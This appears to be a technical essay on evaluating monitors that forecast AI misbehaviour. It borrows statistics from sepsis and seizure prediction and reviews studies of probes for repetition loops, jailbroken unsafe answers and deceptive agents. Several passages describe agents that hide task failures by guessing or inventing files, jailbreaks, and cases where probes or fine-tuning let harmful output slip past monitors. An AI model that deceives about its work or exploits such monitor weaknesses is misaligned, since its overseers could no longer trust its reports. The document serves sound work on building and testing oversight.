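Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay and counted it as an alert if it reached 6 out of 100,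 the hospital's threshold.

They then repeated the calculation with only the scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Finally, they used only the scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, because such an order suggests that the staff already suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
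|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff placed the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Picking patients at random would also be correct about 5% of the time. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Because the model's inputs include antibiotics, some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors' decisions to prescribe them.

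Part of the fall occurs because less information is available early in a hospital stay. A simple model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order.

The 0.47 is probably also too low. The figures in each row of the table imply that 20% to 23% of patients without sepsis triggered an alert, which suggests that the researchers always scored these patients over their whole stay. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, so patients without sepsis had much longer to reach a high score. But this difference in time doesn't affect the sensitivity, and four out of five sepsis patients had no alert before staff acted.

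An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*) that organisations using the model in other clinical workflows had reported benefits for patients. Both findings could be true, since an alert that only confirms a suspicion may still speed up treatment.

The developer of a language-model monitor can run into both problems. If a user asks whether a cited paper really exists, every later activation can reflect that doubt, and a probe may seem to detect the fabrication when it has only detected the user's suspicion. Cutting bad responses off where the misbehaviour begins solves this but makes them shorter than the good ones. If bad responses stop at token 400 and good ones run to token 800, random scores have an AUROC of 400/1,200, or 0.33. The developer should therefore cut the good responses off at matching positions.

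### Comparing a monitor with random alarms

Random alarms catch about 1 − e^(−rT) of events, where r is the alarm rate and T is the occurrence period. Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2006), in *Testing statistical significance of multivariate time series analysis techniques*, turned this into a test for patients with several seizures. If P is the chance of catching one seizure, the chance of catching at least k out of K is

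Σ C(K, j) · Pʲ · (1 − P)ᴷ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to K

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j seizures out of K.

If a device raises 0.15 false alarms an hour and has an occurrence period of 30 minutes, random alarms at the same rate would catch any given seizure with probability P = 1 − e^(−0.075), or 7.2%. For a patient who has five seizures, random alarms would catch at least one 31% of the time and at least two 4.5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the device has to predict at least two of the five to beat chance.

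A signal must predict more events to beat chance if it is the best of many that were tried, as when a developer trains a probe at every layer and reports the best test result. Schelter and colleagues compared 15 pairs of electrodes in each patient. If the pairs are independent and each has a 4.5% chance of predicting two of the five seizures by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁵, or about 50%. The best pair would therefore have to predict three of the five to beat chance. Schelter's method clearly beat chance in two of four patients. In another, it predicted 60% of the seizures at reasonable settings, but luck could explain that result. Winterhalder et al. (2006) applied a random-predictor test to a published warning algorithm and found that it beat chance in only 5 of 10 patients.

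The same calculation works in tokens. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm per 10,000 tokens and the occurrence period is 300 tokens. P is then 1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3%. In 100 bad responses to different prompts, random alarms would catch three onsets on average, and would catch seven or more only 3% of the time. Seven correct warnings would be evidence of a real signal, but a monitor that misses 93 of 100 failures is of little use. With thousands of responses, a tiny advantage over chance becomes statistically significant, so developers should report the size of the advantage as well as its significance.

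A simpler version of the test uses the share of time under warning. According to *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction*, a chance predictor's sensitivity equals that share. If warnings cover 20% of the text, they will cover about 20% of the onsets by chance.

A forecaster can beat random alarms because of data leakage. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (Rasheed, Qadir and colleagues, 2021) reports a sensitivity of 78% with 0.27 false alarms an hour and a 30-minute occurrence period. Random alarms at the same rate would catch about 13% of the seizures. The gap is clearly too large to be luck, but a network that had learned to recognise the recording session could also produce it.

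### Shifting the event times

Another test, used in seizure forecasting, keeps the monitor's alarms in place and moves the seizures to made-up times. If the alarms predict the made-up times as well as the real ones, the monitor has no predictive power. Costa and colleagues moved each seizure to a random point in the quiet recording, calculated the sensitivity and repeated this 30 times. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* used 100 repetitions per patient and preserved the number of seizures and the distribution of the intervals between them.

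Costa and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the real result was above the average shifted result. This test is too lenient because a useless algorithm can often pass it by chance. Suppose a patient has two test seizures and random alarms catch each with a probability of 25%. An algorithm that catches one of the two has a sensitivity of 50%, far enough above the average of 25% to pass the t-test easily, but random alarms would catch at least one 44% of the time. A better rule is to require the real result to beat all of 19 shifted ones, which a useless monitor would do at most 5% of the time.

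Both the formula and shifted seizures assume that a useless predictor raises alarms at a steady rate. *Seizure prediction: Any better than chance?* (Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues, 2009) simulated 100,000 patients with a predictor that had no information about upcoming seizures but raised no alarms for about 7 to 10 hours after each one. Real predictors can behave like this because a seizure disturbs the EEG for hours afterwards. Including those hours pulled the average alarm rate below the actual rate in the later hours, when many of the next seizures came. By the formula, the useless predictor was better than chance in almost 80% of patients, when this should have happened in at most 5%.

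Their solution is to leave the seizures in place and randomise the alarms, while preserving any alarm pattern unrelated to the next seizure, such as the lack of alarms after the previous one.

For a language model, the pattern to preserve is usually the position in the response. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged more tokens in longer good responses. A developer can allow for this by pairing each bad response with a good one that runs at least as far as the onset, and placing a fake onset at the same token. If the monitor warns before 40 of 100 real onsets and 25 of 100 fake ones, only the 15 extra warnings are evidence that it responds to the coming failure. The fake onsets should not go into the bad responses, because an alarm caused by the real failure could then count as a warning of a fake onset.

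### The PREWARN protocol

PREWARN, the evaluation method of De Negri and colleagues, works for any failure with a marked onset:

1. **Set the threshold on validation data.** The operator first chooses which error to limit. For loops, this was the share of good responses with an alarm. For harmful text, where a miss can cost more than a false alarm, it could be the share of failures missed.
2. **Run the monitor on the test data.** The threshold stays fixed, and the software records every flagged token and the first alarm in each response.
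3. **Score the alarms against the onset.** Classification, detection and early warning each get their own measures.

The measures for *classification* are AUROC and the best accuracy any threshold could reach. The measures for *detection* are the share of failures in which the monitor raises any alarm and the share of tokens after the onset that it flags.

*Early warning* has three measures. Warning coverage is the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged failures whose first alarm comes before the onset. The lead is the median distance between the first alarm and the onset. PREWARN also reports how many tokens the monitor flags before the 256-token window, because a monitor that flags tokens everywhere will also have high warning coverage.

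Unlike the seizure researchers, De Negri and colleagues set no intervention time or occurrence period. An alarm counts as early whether it comes one token or 3,000 tokens before onset, so the early-warning rate can overstate the performance of monitors that fire very early.

### Results for repetition loops

The main test used responses to 365 prompts held out of training and capped the false-alarm rate at 5%. The responses included 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral. De Negri and colleagues compared their probes with random alarms and with simple rules that need no training. One rule raises an alarm when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit. Others measure how repetitive the recent text is, or the model's confidence in its next token. The table gives the early-warning rates and includes the best rule of each kind.

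| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Length | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repetition in the text | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Model's confidence | 13% | 12% | 8% |
| Probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The probe's median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began for Apertus and 137 before it for Llama, but 108 tokens after it for Mistral. The Mistral probe is still a good detector, since it eventually flagged 99% of the loops. Adding adapters and choosing the best layer for them raised Mistral's early-warning rate to only 39%.

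The length rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models and beat the probe on two of them. But it can never warn of a loop before it starts, and its median alarm came between 2,958 and 3,688 tokens after the loop had started.

The table understates the probes' advantage over random alarms, because the early-warning rate leaves out loops without any alarm. The probes flagged nearly every loop, while random alarms flagged only about a third. Multiplying that share by the early-warning rate shows that random alarms came before the onset in 8% of all loops for Apertus, 10% for Llama and 6% for Mistral.

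The same correction helps the repetition rules, which warned before 28%, 36% and 20% of all loops. De Negri and colleagues' conclusion that no untrained rule warns much more often than random alarms holds only among the flagged loops. The repetition rules flag responses that are repetitive from the start, and some of these later fall into a loop. On Mistral, the probe was only six percentage points better than a repetition rule.

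These figures are less precise than the paper's error margins imply, because the margins cover only the differences between three training runs. If the 116 Apertus loops were independent, the 66% would have a margin of about nine percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, since several loops can come from the same prompt. On Apertus and Llama, the gap between the probe and random alarms is too large for this extra uncertainty to explain.

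How early the alarms come depends heavily on the budget:

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 10% | 75% | 72% | 38% |

At the 1% false-alarm budget, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models. A lead time is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. De Negri and colleagues describe an earlier loop detector with lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens, about ten times as long as theirs, but it had false-positive rates of 24% to 34%.

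An operator also needs to know how often a loop follows an alarm raised while the text still looks fine. About 32 of every 1,000 Apertus responses contain a loop. At the 5% budget, the probe raises an alarm before 21 of these loops and raises about 54 false alarms, so a loop follows 28% of these alarms. The same calculation gives 48% for Llama and 32% for Mistral. These rates may be good enough for automatically resampling a few sentences, but a human reviewer would find most of the alarms false.

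### New kinds of prompts

De Negri and colleagues also tested the probes on competitive programming and medical questions, which they had kept out of the training and validation data. The early-warning rate fell to 46% for Apertus, 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, compared with 22%, 14% and 20% for random alarms.

The probes may still forecast as well on the new prompts as on familiar ones. Only 0.3% of good responses to the new prompts raised an alarm, far below the 5% false-alarm budget, so the monitors were much stricter than intended. On familiar prompts with a 1% budget, Llama and Mistral had similar early-warning rates, 18% and 8%. Setting a new threshold using good responses to the new prompts might recover many of the lost warnings, but the paper doesn't test this.

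The type of task also matters. Llama's probe warned before 65% to 77% of flagged loops on the three sets of maths problems. These sets supplied 80% of the loops in the main test, so the 59% average mostly reflects the probe's performance on maths. It warned before only 26% of flagged loops on instruction-following prompts, which were also in its training data, and the rate was the same on the new programming problems.

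### Comparisons that a claim has to survive

The developer should compare the probe with five simpler monitors. Each needs its own threshold, set to keep false alarms within the same limit, and all of them have to run on the same responses.

| Comparison | How to build it | What it means if the probe does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | Flag tokens at random | The early alarms are luck |
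| Length | Raise an alarm at a length that few good responses exceed | The probe may only track how long the response has run |
| Prompt only | Score the prompt once, before the first token | The probe only recognises risky prompts |
| Text so far | Have a capable language model read the text and estimate the risk | The activations add no accuracy |
| Model's confidence | Average the probabilities of recent tokens | A signal that needs no training is enough |

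The loop experiments cover random alarms and confidence well, but their *length* rule was a weak baseline because it waits for the last possible token. A stronger rule would raise an alarm at the length that only 5% of good responses exceed. Using length alone, it would warn of every loop that begins after that point. This matters for Apertus and Llama, whose loops usually begin late.

The experiments include no *prompt-only* monitor. Such a monitor raises all its alarms before the first token, so its early-warning rate is 100% however few failures it catches. On the new prompts, the Apertus probe with adapters at its best layer warned before all 24 loops, by a median of 632 tokens, with false alarms on 0.2% of good responses. It also flagged 92% of the tokens before the 256-token window, so it was raising alarms almost from the start. Programming problems produced 23 of the 24 loops, and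 since the model answered each prompt ten times, the loops may come from only a few prompts. The probe may have recognised either responses that were heading for a loop or the kind of problem that causes loops. Comparing looping and good responses to the same prompt would help to show which.

The experiments also don't compare the probe with a *capable reader* of the text. Their text rules only count repetitions, while a strong language model might detect that an argument has stopped making progress. Since the text and the model's weights determine the activations, such a reader could well match the probe. For a fair test, the reader should receive everything the monitored model receives, and its reading time should be subtracted from its lead time. PreAct-Bench (2026), as De Negri and colleagues describe it, comes close to this comparison. Language models and a linear probe receive the record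 of an agent up to its first openly unethical step and must predict whether that step is coming. But the benchmark uses balanced pairs and sets no false-alarm budget.

A model's confidence is a weak baseline for predicting loops, because it rises only once the model is repeating itself. It may be a much stronger baseline for predicting fabricated facts, because confidence may be low before the model writes the invented name.

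### What loops can show about deception and harm

The loop results show that, in at least some models, activations can contain a usable signal before a failure is visible in the text. All three models have seven or eight billion parameters and 32 layers, yet the probes worked much better on two than on the third. A developer who finds early warnings of deception in one model therefore can't assume they exist in another.

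Deception and harm may not have early signs similar to those of loops. A loop may develop from text that is already repetitive, so the activations may change gradually, whereas a lie may come from a single decision with no gradual build-up. But if the model makes that decision early in a long chain of thought, the warning could come much earlier than it does for loops.

The harm from a late alarm also depends on the type of misbehaviour. An alarm 108 tokens after a loop starts still stops most of it, but an agent can send a password to a stranger in 20 tokens.

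A model also gains nothing from hiding a loop, so results on loops are weak evidence about the risk that training teaches a model to deceive without setting off a probe. De Negri and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning changed a model's activations so much that a probe no longer recognised a harmful state.

The start of a loop is easier to mark than the start of harmful text. If careful readers disagree by a hundred tokens about where the harmful text starts, a lead like Llama's 137 tokens would be hard to distinguish from a difference in labelling.

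## Results for unsafe answers

A monitor can forecast an unsafe answer before the model writes its first token, just after that token, or during the chain of thought. An earlier forecast gives the operator more time to act, but the model has computed less by then, and whether the answer will be unsafe may not yet be determined.

### Before the first token

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on activations from layer 18 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the activations at the last prompt token, when the model has read the whole request but written nothing. For unsafe answers, they used malicious and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and trained a probe to predict whether it would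 refuse or comply.

The probe makes a prediction only when it is confident enough. Ashok and May set the threshold with a method based on *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to limit how often a classifier is wrong. They take the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on the validation data are correct. Suppose that on 200 validation prompts, the probe gives these results:

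| Confidence of at least | Prompts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 92 (92%) |
| 75% | 130 | 117 (90%) |
| 70% | 150 | 131 (87%) |

The threshold is then 75%. If the probe's confidence on a new prompt is below this, the system makes no prediction and lets the model write.

On WildJailbreak, the probe was confident enough to make a prediction for 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. On two datasets of questions that the model might decline as unanswerable, it made predictions for only 44% and just over 15% of the questions.

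The 90% accuracy target covers refusals and harmful answers together, so a probe can meet it and still miss most attacks. If 50 of 1,000 confident cases end in a harmful answer, a probe that always predicts a refusal is 95% accurate but catches none of them. Accuracy can also fall below the target on new data. In a test of whether answers would follow a required format, it dropped to 84% on one dataset. The method's guarantee assumes that new prompts resemble the validation prompts, but people inventing new jailbreaks have a strong incentive to write prompts that don't.

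A warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%, according to the abstract of the final version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. If 300 of 1,000 attacks succeeded without the system, about 27 would succeed with it. The abstract doesn't give the share of harmless requests that the system blocks by mistake, so we can't judge its usefulness from the 91% alone.

Reading the prompt even earlier seems to help little. On one set of multiple-choice questions, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and accuracy jumped only at the final prompt tokens. Ri and colleagues found a similar jump for refusals. The probes also did slightly worse when the model then wrote a longer answer.

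### After the first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes its forecast after one token. In each layer, a linear classifier picks out the numbers in the activation that matter most for predicting harm. ForeSight groups the numbers that tend to rise and fall together, averages each group, and passes the averages from all the layers to a small neural network. The network raises an alarm when its score reaches 0.5.

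The team tested ForeSight on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three language models judged each complete answer, and the team kept only the answers on which all three agreed. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline answers that a live monitor would have to classify.

The main measure was F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number:

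F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

With 16 hits, 4 misses and 49 false alarms, F1 is 32/85, or 0.38. Researchers often report it multiplied by 100. Like the positive predictive value, F1 depends on how common the bad cases are.

ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of ten tests, with scores from 64 to 83. Its competitors included safety models that read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. But some of these results are based on very few harmful answers. On one benchmark, HarmEval, a text classifier reached an accuracy of 98.94% and an F1 of 49.73 for Qwen. If F1 is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, a classifier would get exactly these scores by labelling all 94 answers harmless when one of them is harmful. ForeSight's score of 83.06 then means that it detected the harmful answer and wrongly flagged one harmless answer. Its lead of 26.5 points over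 the next-best method therefore comes from that one harmful answer.

By the same arithmetic, ForeSight caught about 33 of Qwen's 59 harmful answers (56%) across all five benchmarks and raised false alarms on about 20 of 518 harmless ones (4%). That is a respectable result for a forecast made after one token, although the team didn't set the threshold to keep false alarms under a chosen limit.

The published scores overstate ForeSight's lead over Latent Guard, a rival method that also reads the first token's activations. Latent Guard's published scores for Qwen match the F1 for harmful answers alone, whereas ForeSight's match the average F1 over both classes, which is usually higher when harm is rare. ForeSight leads by 16 to 39 points on the published scores, but when both methods are scored by the average, it leads by 4 to 9 points on four benchmarks and trails by one point on the fifth.

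ForeSight also did much worse on unfamiliar data. When the team trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73 to 52 for Llama and from 77 to 63 for Qwen. Labelling every answer harmless would score between 38 and 50 on most of these benchmarks, so ForeSight kept little predictive power for Llama.

### During the reasoning

A chain of thought gives a monitor more to read before the answer begins. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied five open-weight reasoning models whose training on maths and science had weakened their tendency to refuse. Every prompt was harmful. The researchers cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn, had the model write a final answer from there, and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. They compressed the activation at the end of the sentence to 50 numbers,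 which a linear probe then read.

Seven computer-science graduate students also tried to predict the answers from the reasoning text. On 60 test cases, the probe, trained on only 100 examples, had a higher F1 than either the students or GPT-4.1, which had received the same examples. Students who had studied those examples did worse than students who hadn't. In interviews, the students who had studied them seemed to have picked up misleading cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

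The larger tests compared the probe with several text monitors. F1 is for *safe* answers, which were usually rarer than unsafe ones. The guessing column gives the score of a classifier that predicts "safe" at random, as often as safe answers actually occur.

| Model and benchmark | Guessing | Best text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 27 | 52 | 69 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 24 | 52 | 71 |
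| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 33 | 65 | 74 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 14 | 47 | 55 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 45 | 67 | 75 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 23 | 44 | 56 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 26 | 52 | 58 |

The probe has the best score in every row, but its lead in the last two is less clear than it appears. On a measure that averages over all thresholds, the best text monitor scored slightly higher than the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen (both round to 53) and clearly higher for R1-Distill-Llama (61 against 54). The text monitors in these larger tests were also fairly weak. The strongest general-purpose one was GPT-4.1-nano, and a current frontier model reading the same text might do much better.

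Chan and colleagues tested early warning by applying the probe partway through longer chains of thought from s1.1-7B. After 30 to 40 sentences, it predicted the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, the F1 for predictions that far ahead was 35 to 40. The researchers suggest waiting for about half of the reasoning before relying on the forecast.

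Probes trained on complete chains of thought did even better at these early predictions than probes trained specifically to look ahead. Kortukov and colleagues found that detection probes do badly early in the reasoning, but they trained their probe on finished answers rather than on the reasoning before the answer. A developer may therefore not need a separate probe for every lead time, as long as the training data come from before the misbehaviour begins.

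### Combining readings from many tokens

A probe's score can change sharply from one token to the next, so a developer has to decide how to combine the readings. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The first reads only the last token before the answer. *Average pooling* takes the mean over all tokens, and *max pooling* keeps the highest value that each of the probe's learned features has reached.

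Averaging scores can fail badly on long texts because a few high scores may barely change the average. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token chain of thought score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is only 0.06 and the last token probably scores 0.05, but the maximum is 0.9. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that averaged linear probes missed 99% of attacks in long inputs in tests by Google DeepMind, and that the researchers switched to a version of the maximum.

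On harmful answers, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with average pooling and 0.72 with the last token alone. The last token's score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. These averages include probes trained on text from other sources. For probes trained on the model's own reasoning and answers, AUROC was about 0.86 with the last token and about 0.96 with max pooling, so the advantage of max pooling was about half as large.

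Language models that read the chain of thought had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88, but they did not see the user's request. The pooled probes read activations from both the request and the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the probes' advantage comes from reading activations.

The reasoning and the answer didn't match in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The most worrying mismatch is a harmful answer after safe-looking reasoning, because a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably let it through. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught only about 40% of these answers. Such cases are too rare to affect the overall AUROC much, so it can be above 0.9 even when the probes miss most of them.

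Some of the missed answers may be harmless. The labels came from a safety classifier called WildGuard. One example in the paper is a list of prank-call ideas that includes pretending to be a stranded hiker. In a much more serious example, the model planned to avoid harmful content in a simulation of cyberbullying and then wrote messages encouraging suicide.

The team also trained a second classifier on how the pooled score changed over time, including its trend, peaks and final value. In the 34 combinations of model and data where the original probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised the AUROC by 0.22 on average. For harmful answers, the most useful features described where the score settled. These features appear late in the reasoning, and the forecasts did improve gradually as the classifier saw more of it, but they gained little after about 1,000 tokens.

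### Monitors that read the text as it appears

Text monitors can forecast too. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamGuard, a monitor trained on sampled continuations. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models write four continuations each, a safety model scores all 16, and StreamGuard learns to predict the average score. A text that begins with the first words of bomb-making instructions should therefore score high before it contains any usable detail. Because the continuations come from a fixed set of models, the score estimates what a typical model would write next rather than what the monitored model will write.

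The natural comparison is Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns to recognise the point where an answer has *already* become unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues ran both on 813 unsafe answers and counted an alarm only after two unsafe readings in a row. An alarm was "on time" if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence.

| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
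| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream, with a similar false-alarm rate of about 4.5% on a separate set of harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones. Among the answers each monitor caught, about 97% of StreamGuard's alarms and 98% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's were on time. Training on future risk seems to have made StreamGuard better at detecting unsafe answers, but this test provides no evidence that it raises alarms earlier.

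The test could hardly have shown an advantage in timing anyway, because the first sentence was already unsafe in 91% of the answers. That left almost no harmless text in which to raise an early alarm. A better test would use answers that turn unsafe after several harmless paragraphs, together with harmless answers of the same length.

Li, Sheng and colleagues aimed for early stopping instead of forecasting, so their monitor normally stops an answer soon after the harm begins.

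Streaming monitors have other weaknesses. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that existing monitors often block sensitive but harmless content and become less reliable against jailbreaks. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a streaming monitor that reads activations, criticises earlier work for training and testing monitors on public datasets instead of the monitored model's own output.

These studies use the word "early" in different ways:

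| Work | When an alarm counts as early or on time |
|---|---|
| Ashok and May | Always, since every prediction comes before the first token |
| Wang and colleagues | Always, since every prediction comes after one token |
| Chan and colleagues | A chosen number of sentences before the reasoning ends |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Before the answer, after all or part of the reasoning |
| Kavumba and colleagues | Up to the end of the first unsafe sentence |
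| Qwen3Guard's own evaluation | Within the first unsafe sentence; earlier alarms count separately |
| Li, Sheng and colleagues | After several flagged words, before the answer is complete |

The four activation studies predict whether the answer as a whole will be judged unsafe, and none of them identifies where the harm begins. Their alarms come before the answer or right at its start, so they give real advance warning if only the answer can do harm. If users can also read the chain of thought, they may see harmful instructions before the probe raises an alarm.

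### Recognising the request or foreseeing the answer

The main objection to these forecasts is that a probe may detect only that the request is harmful. Harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests, so such a probe would score well on any test that mixes harmful and harmless prompts. Two of the activation studies are especially open to this objection. Ashok and May told the model to refuse malicious requests, which ties the outcome closely to the type of request. The pooled probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues read the request directly, and max pooling preserves any strong sign of harm in it.

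Probes that recognise requests also have faults. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models. These probes, which read the last prompt token, caught most plain harmful requests but missed many jailbreaks, and they raised false alarms on harmless prompts about safety-related topics. Wang, Wei and colleagues (a different team from ForeSight's) ran controlled experiments in *False Sense of Security* and found that probes for malicious prompts had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

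The experiments by Chan and colleagues answer part of the objection, because every prompt was harmful and a probe could not predict the outcome just by recognising harm. But a probe could still learn *which* harmful requests the model usually refuses. The probe's F1 was already about 50 before any reasoning and rose to between 75 and 80 by the end, so the reasoning clearly made the outcome easier to predict. Some of that gain could still come from a clearer signal of how risky the request is, since the model continues to process the request as it reasons.

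Settling the question requires comparing harmful and safe answers to the same prompt. None of the four activation studies reports this comparison as its main result, although Chan and colleagues generated many answers per prompt and could probably make it from their data.

Kortukov and colleagues provide the best evidence from identical prompts. They let a probe choose among continuations of the same partial response, which reduced misbehaviour, though sometimes only slightly. AERIC's training on safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts provides some further evidence, but its published scores mix different prompts.

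Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a score of 0.92 across prompts. Scores within a prompt will probably be much lower, since Jia and colleagues found a ceiling of about 0.78 for agent runs from the same starting point.

The distinction between detecting a harmful request and predicting a harmful answer matters less to an operator who only wants to stop harmful chat answers. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 950 and answers 50. A probe that flags all 1,000 is wrong about the answer 95% of the time, but users lose almost nothing when the operator blocks a refusal. The more serious mistakes are on harmless requests that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. The operator can reduce these by sending flagged cases to a second check, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), where a linear probe is the first of two stages.

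The distinction matters much more when the request is harmless but the model misbehaves, because a probe that detects harmful requests gives no warning in that case.

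## Results for deception and fabrication

Deception and fabrication often follow harmless requests. When a user asks an agent to summarise a file, or asks a chatbot who led a study, the request contains nothing dangerous for a probe to detect. The probe has to predict the misbehaviour from internal states that arise while the model works on the task.

### Agents that hide a failure

Li, Guo and colleagues gave agents built on Qwen3-14B five kinds of task that they could not properly complete. Three involved a broken tool, a file without the necessary information, and a decoy file. The other two were longer jobs in which either a download tool or the target file was missing. Nobody told the agents to lie. An agent could report the problem or hide it by guessing, using a different source or inventing a file. The researchers trained their detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500. Half the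 runs in each set were deceptive.

The detector averages the activations over the tokens of each step and then over the steps, separately at every layer. It compares the result with the honest and deceptive training runs, using a measure of distance learned from those runs:

score = distance from honest runs − distance from deceptive runs

A high score means that the run looks more like the deceptive ones.

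The detector's AUROC was 0.89 when it used every step before the decisive one. The researchers then removed the last step, the last two, and so on, training a new detector each time. The AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.90 and was highest with the last seven steps removed.

Removing the latest evidence should not normally improve a forecast. The score probably rose because the set of test runs changed. A run needs at least eight steps before the decisive one to have any left after seven are removed, so the short runs drop out and the two longer jobs probably dominate. The paper doesn't report how many runs remain, so the 0.90 may describe a much smaller and easier set than the 0.89.

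The team also counted steps from the start of each run. Averaged over the eight detectors, the AUROC was 0.51 after the first step, about the same as guessing, and 0.80 after ten steps. These figures better reflect real use, because a live monitor knows how many steps have passed but not how many remain before the decisive one. They may still overstate performance, since the ten-step figure excludes every run that had already reached its decisive step.

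The 0.51 could also be too low, because the team trained the detectors on averages over many steps and didn't retrain them for the first step alone. The paper also states that most detectors were close to chance after eleven steps, which may be a misprint for the first step. If it isn't, the signal disappears immediately after its peak.

The detector's weak performance at the start of a run is some evidence that it does more than recognise risky tasks. The agents ran at temperature 0, so the task and the tools' replies largely determined each run, and a detector that only recognised risky tasks should have performed well from the first step. But whatever the detector picks up later may also be visible in the text, for example when an agent has tried the same download three times. Li, Guo and colleagues don't compare their detector with a monitor that reads the text.

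### What happens when deception is rare

In the paper's steering experiment, the detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive runs (86%) and 48 of the 250 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 19% that the paper does not report.

Real agents deceive much less often than half the time. *AgentDecept* tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and added pressure through devices like a corrupted file or a notice from a supposed authority. Claude Opus 5 deceived in none of its runs, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in about 2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25%. The rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because the researchers designed these tasks to tempt the agents. The table shows how the detector by Li, Guo and colleagues would perform at three of these rates if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

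| Deceptive runs per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 432 | 96 | 82% |
| 250 | 216 | 144 | 60% |
| 20 | 17 | 188 | 8% |

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many deceptive runs the detector would then miss. The loss can be large, as it was for a probe for false statements that *AgentDecept* also tested. That probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. It caught all 37 deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless turns, but only 57% of them at 2% and 19% at 1%. The runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so if errors were independent, 15% of honest runs would contain a false alarm even at the 1% setting, and 56% would at the 5% setting. Gao's prompt-injection probes also had a high AUROC without providing a usable alarm.

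The *AgentDecept* probe is also a detector, because it scores the whole run, including the false report. It reads the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processes the finished transcript.

### Steering the flagged runs

Li, Guo and colleagues then tried to change the outcome of the 264 flagged runs. At every layer, they added a vector pointing from the average deceptive activation to the average honest one. Of the 216 deceptive runs, 121 became honest (56%), 88 stayed deceptive and 7 produced invalid output. Across the whole test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50% to 72%.

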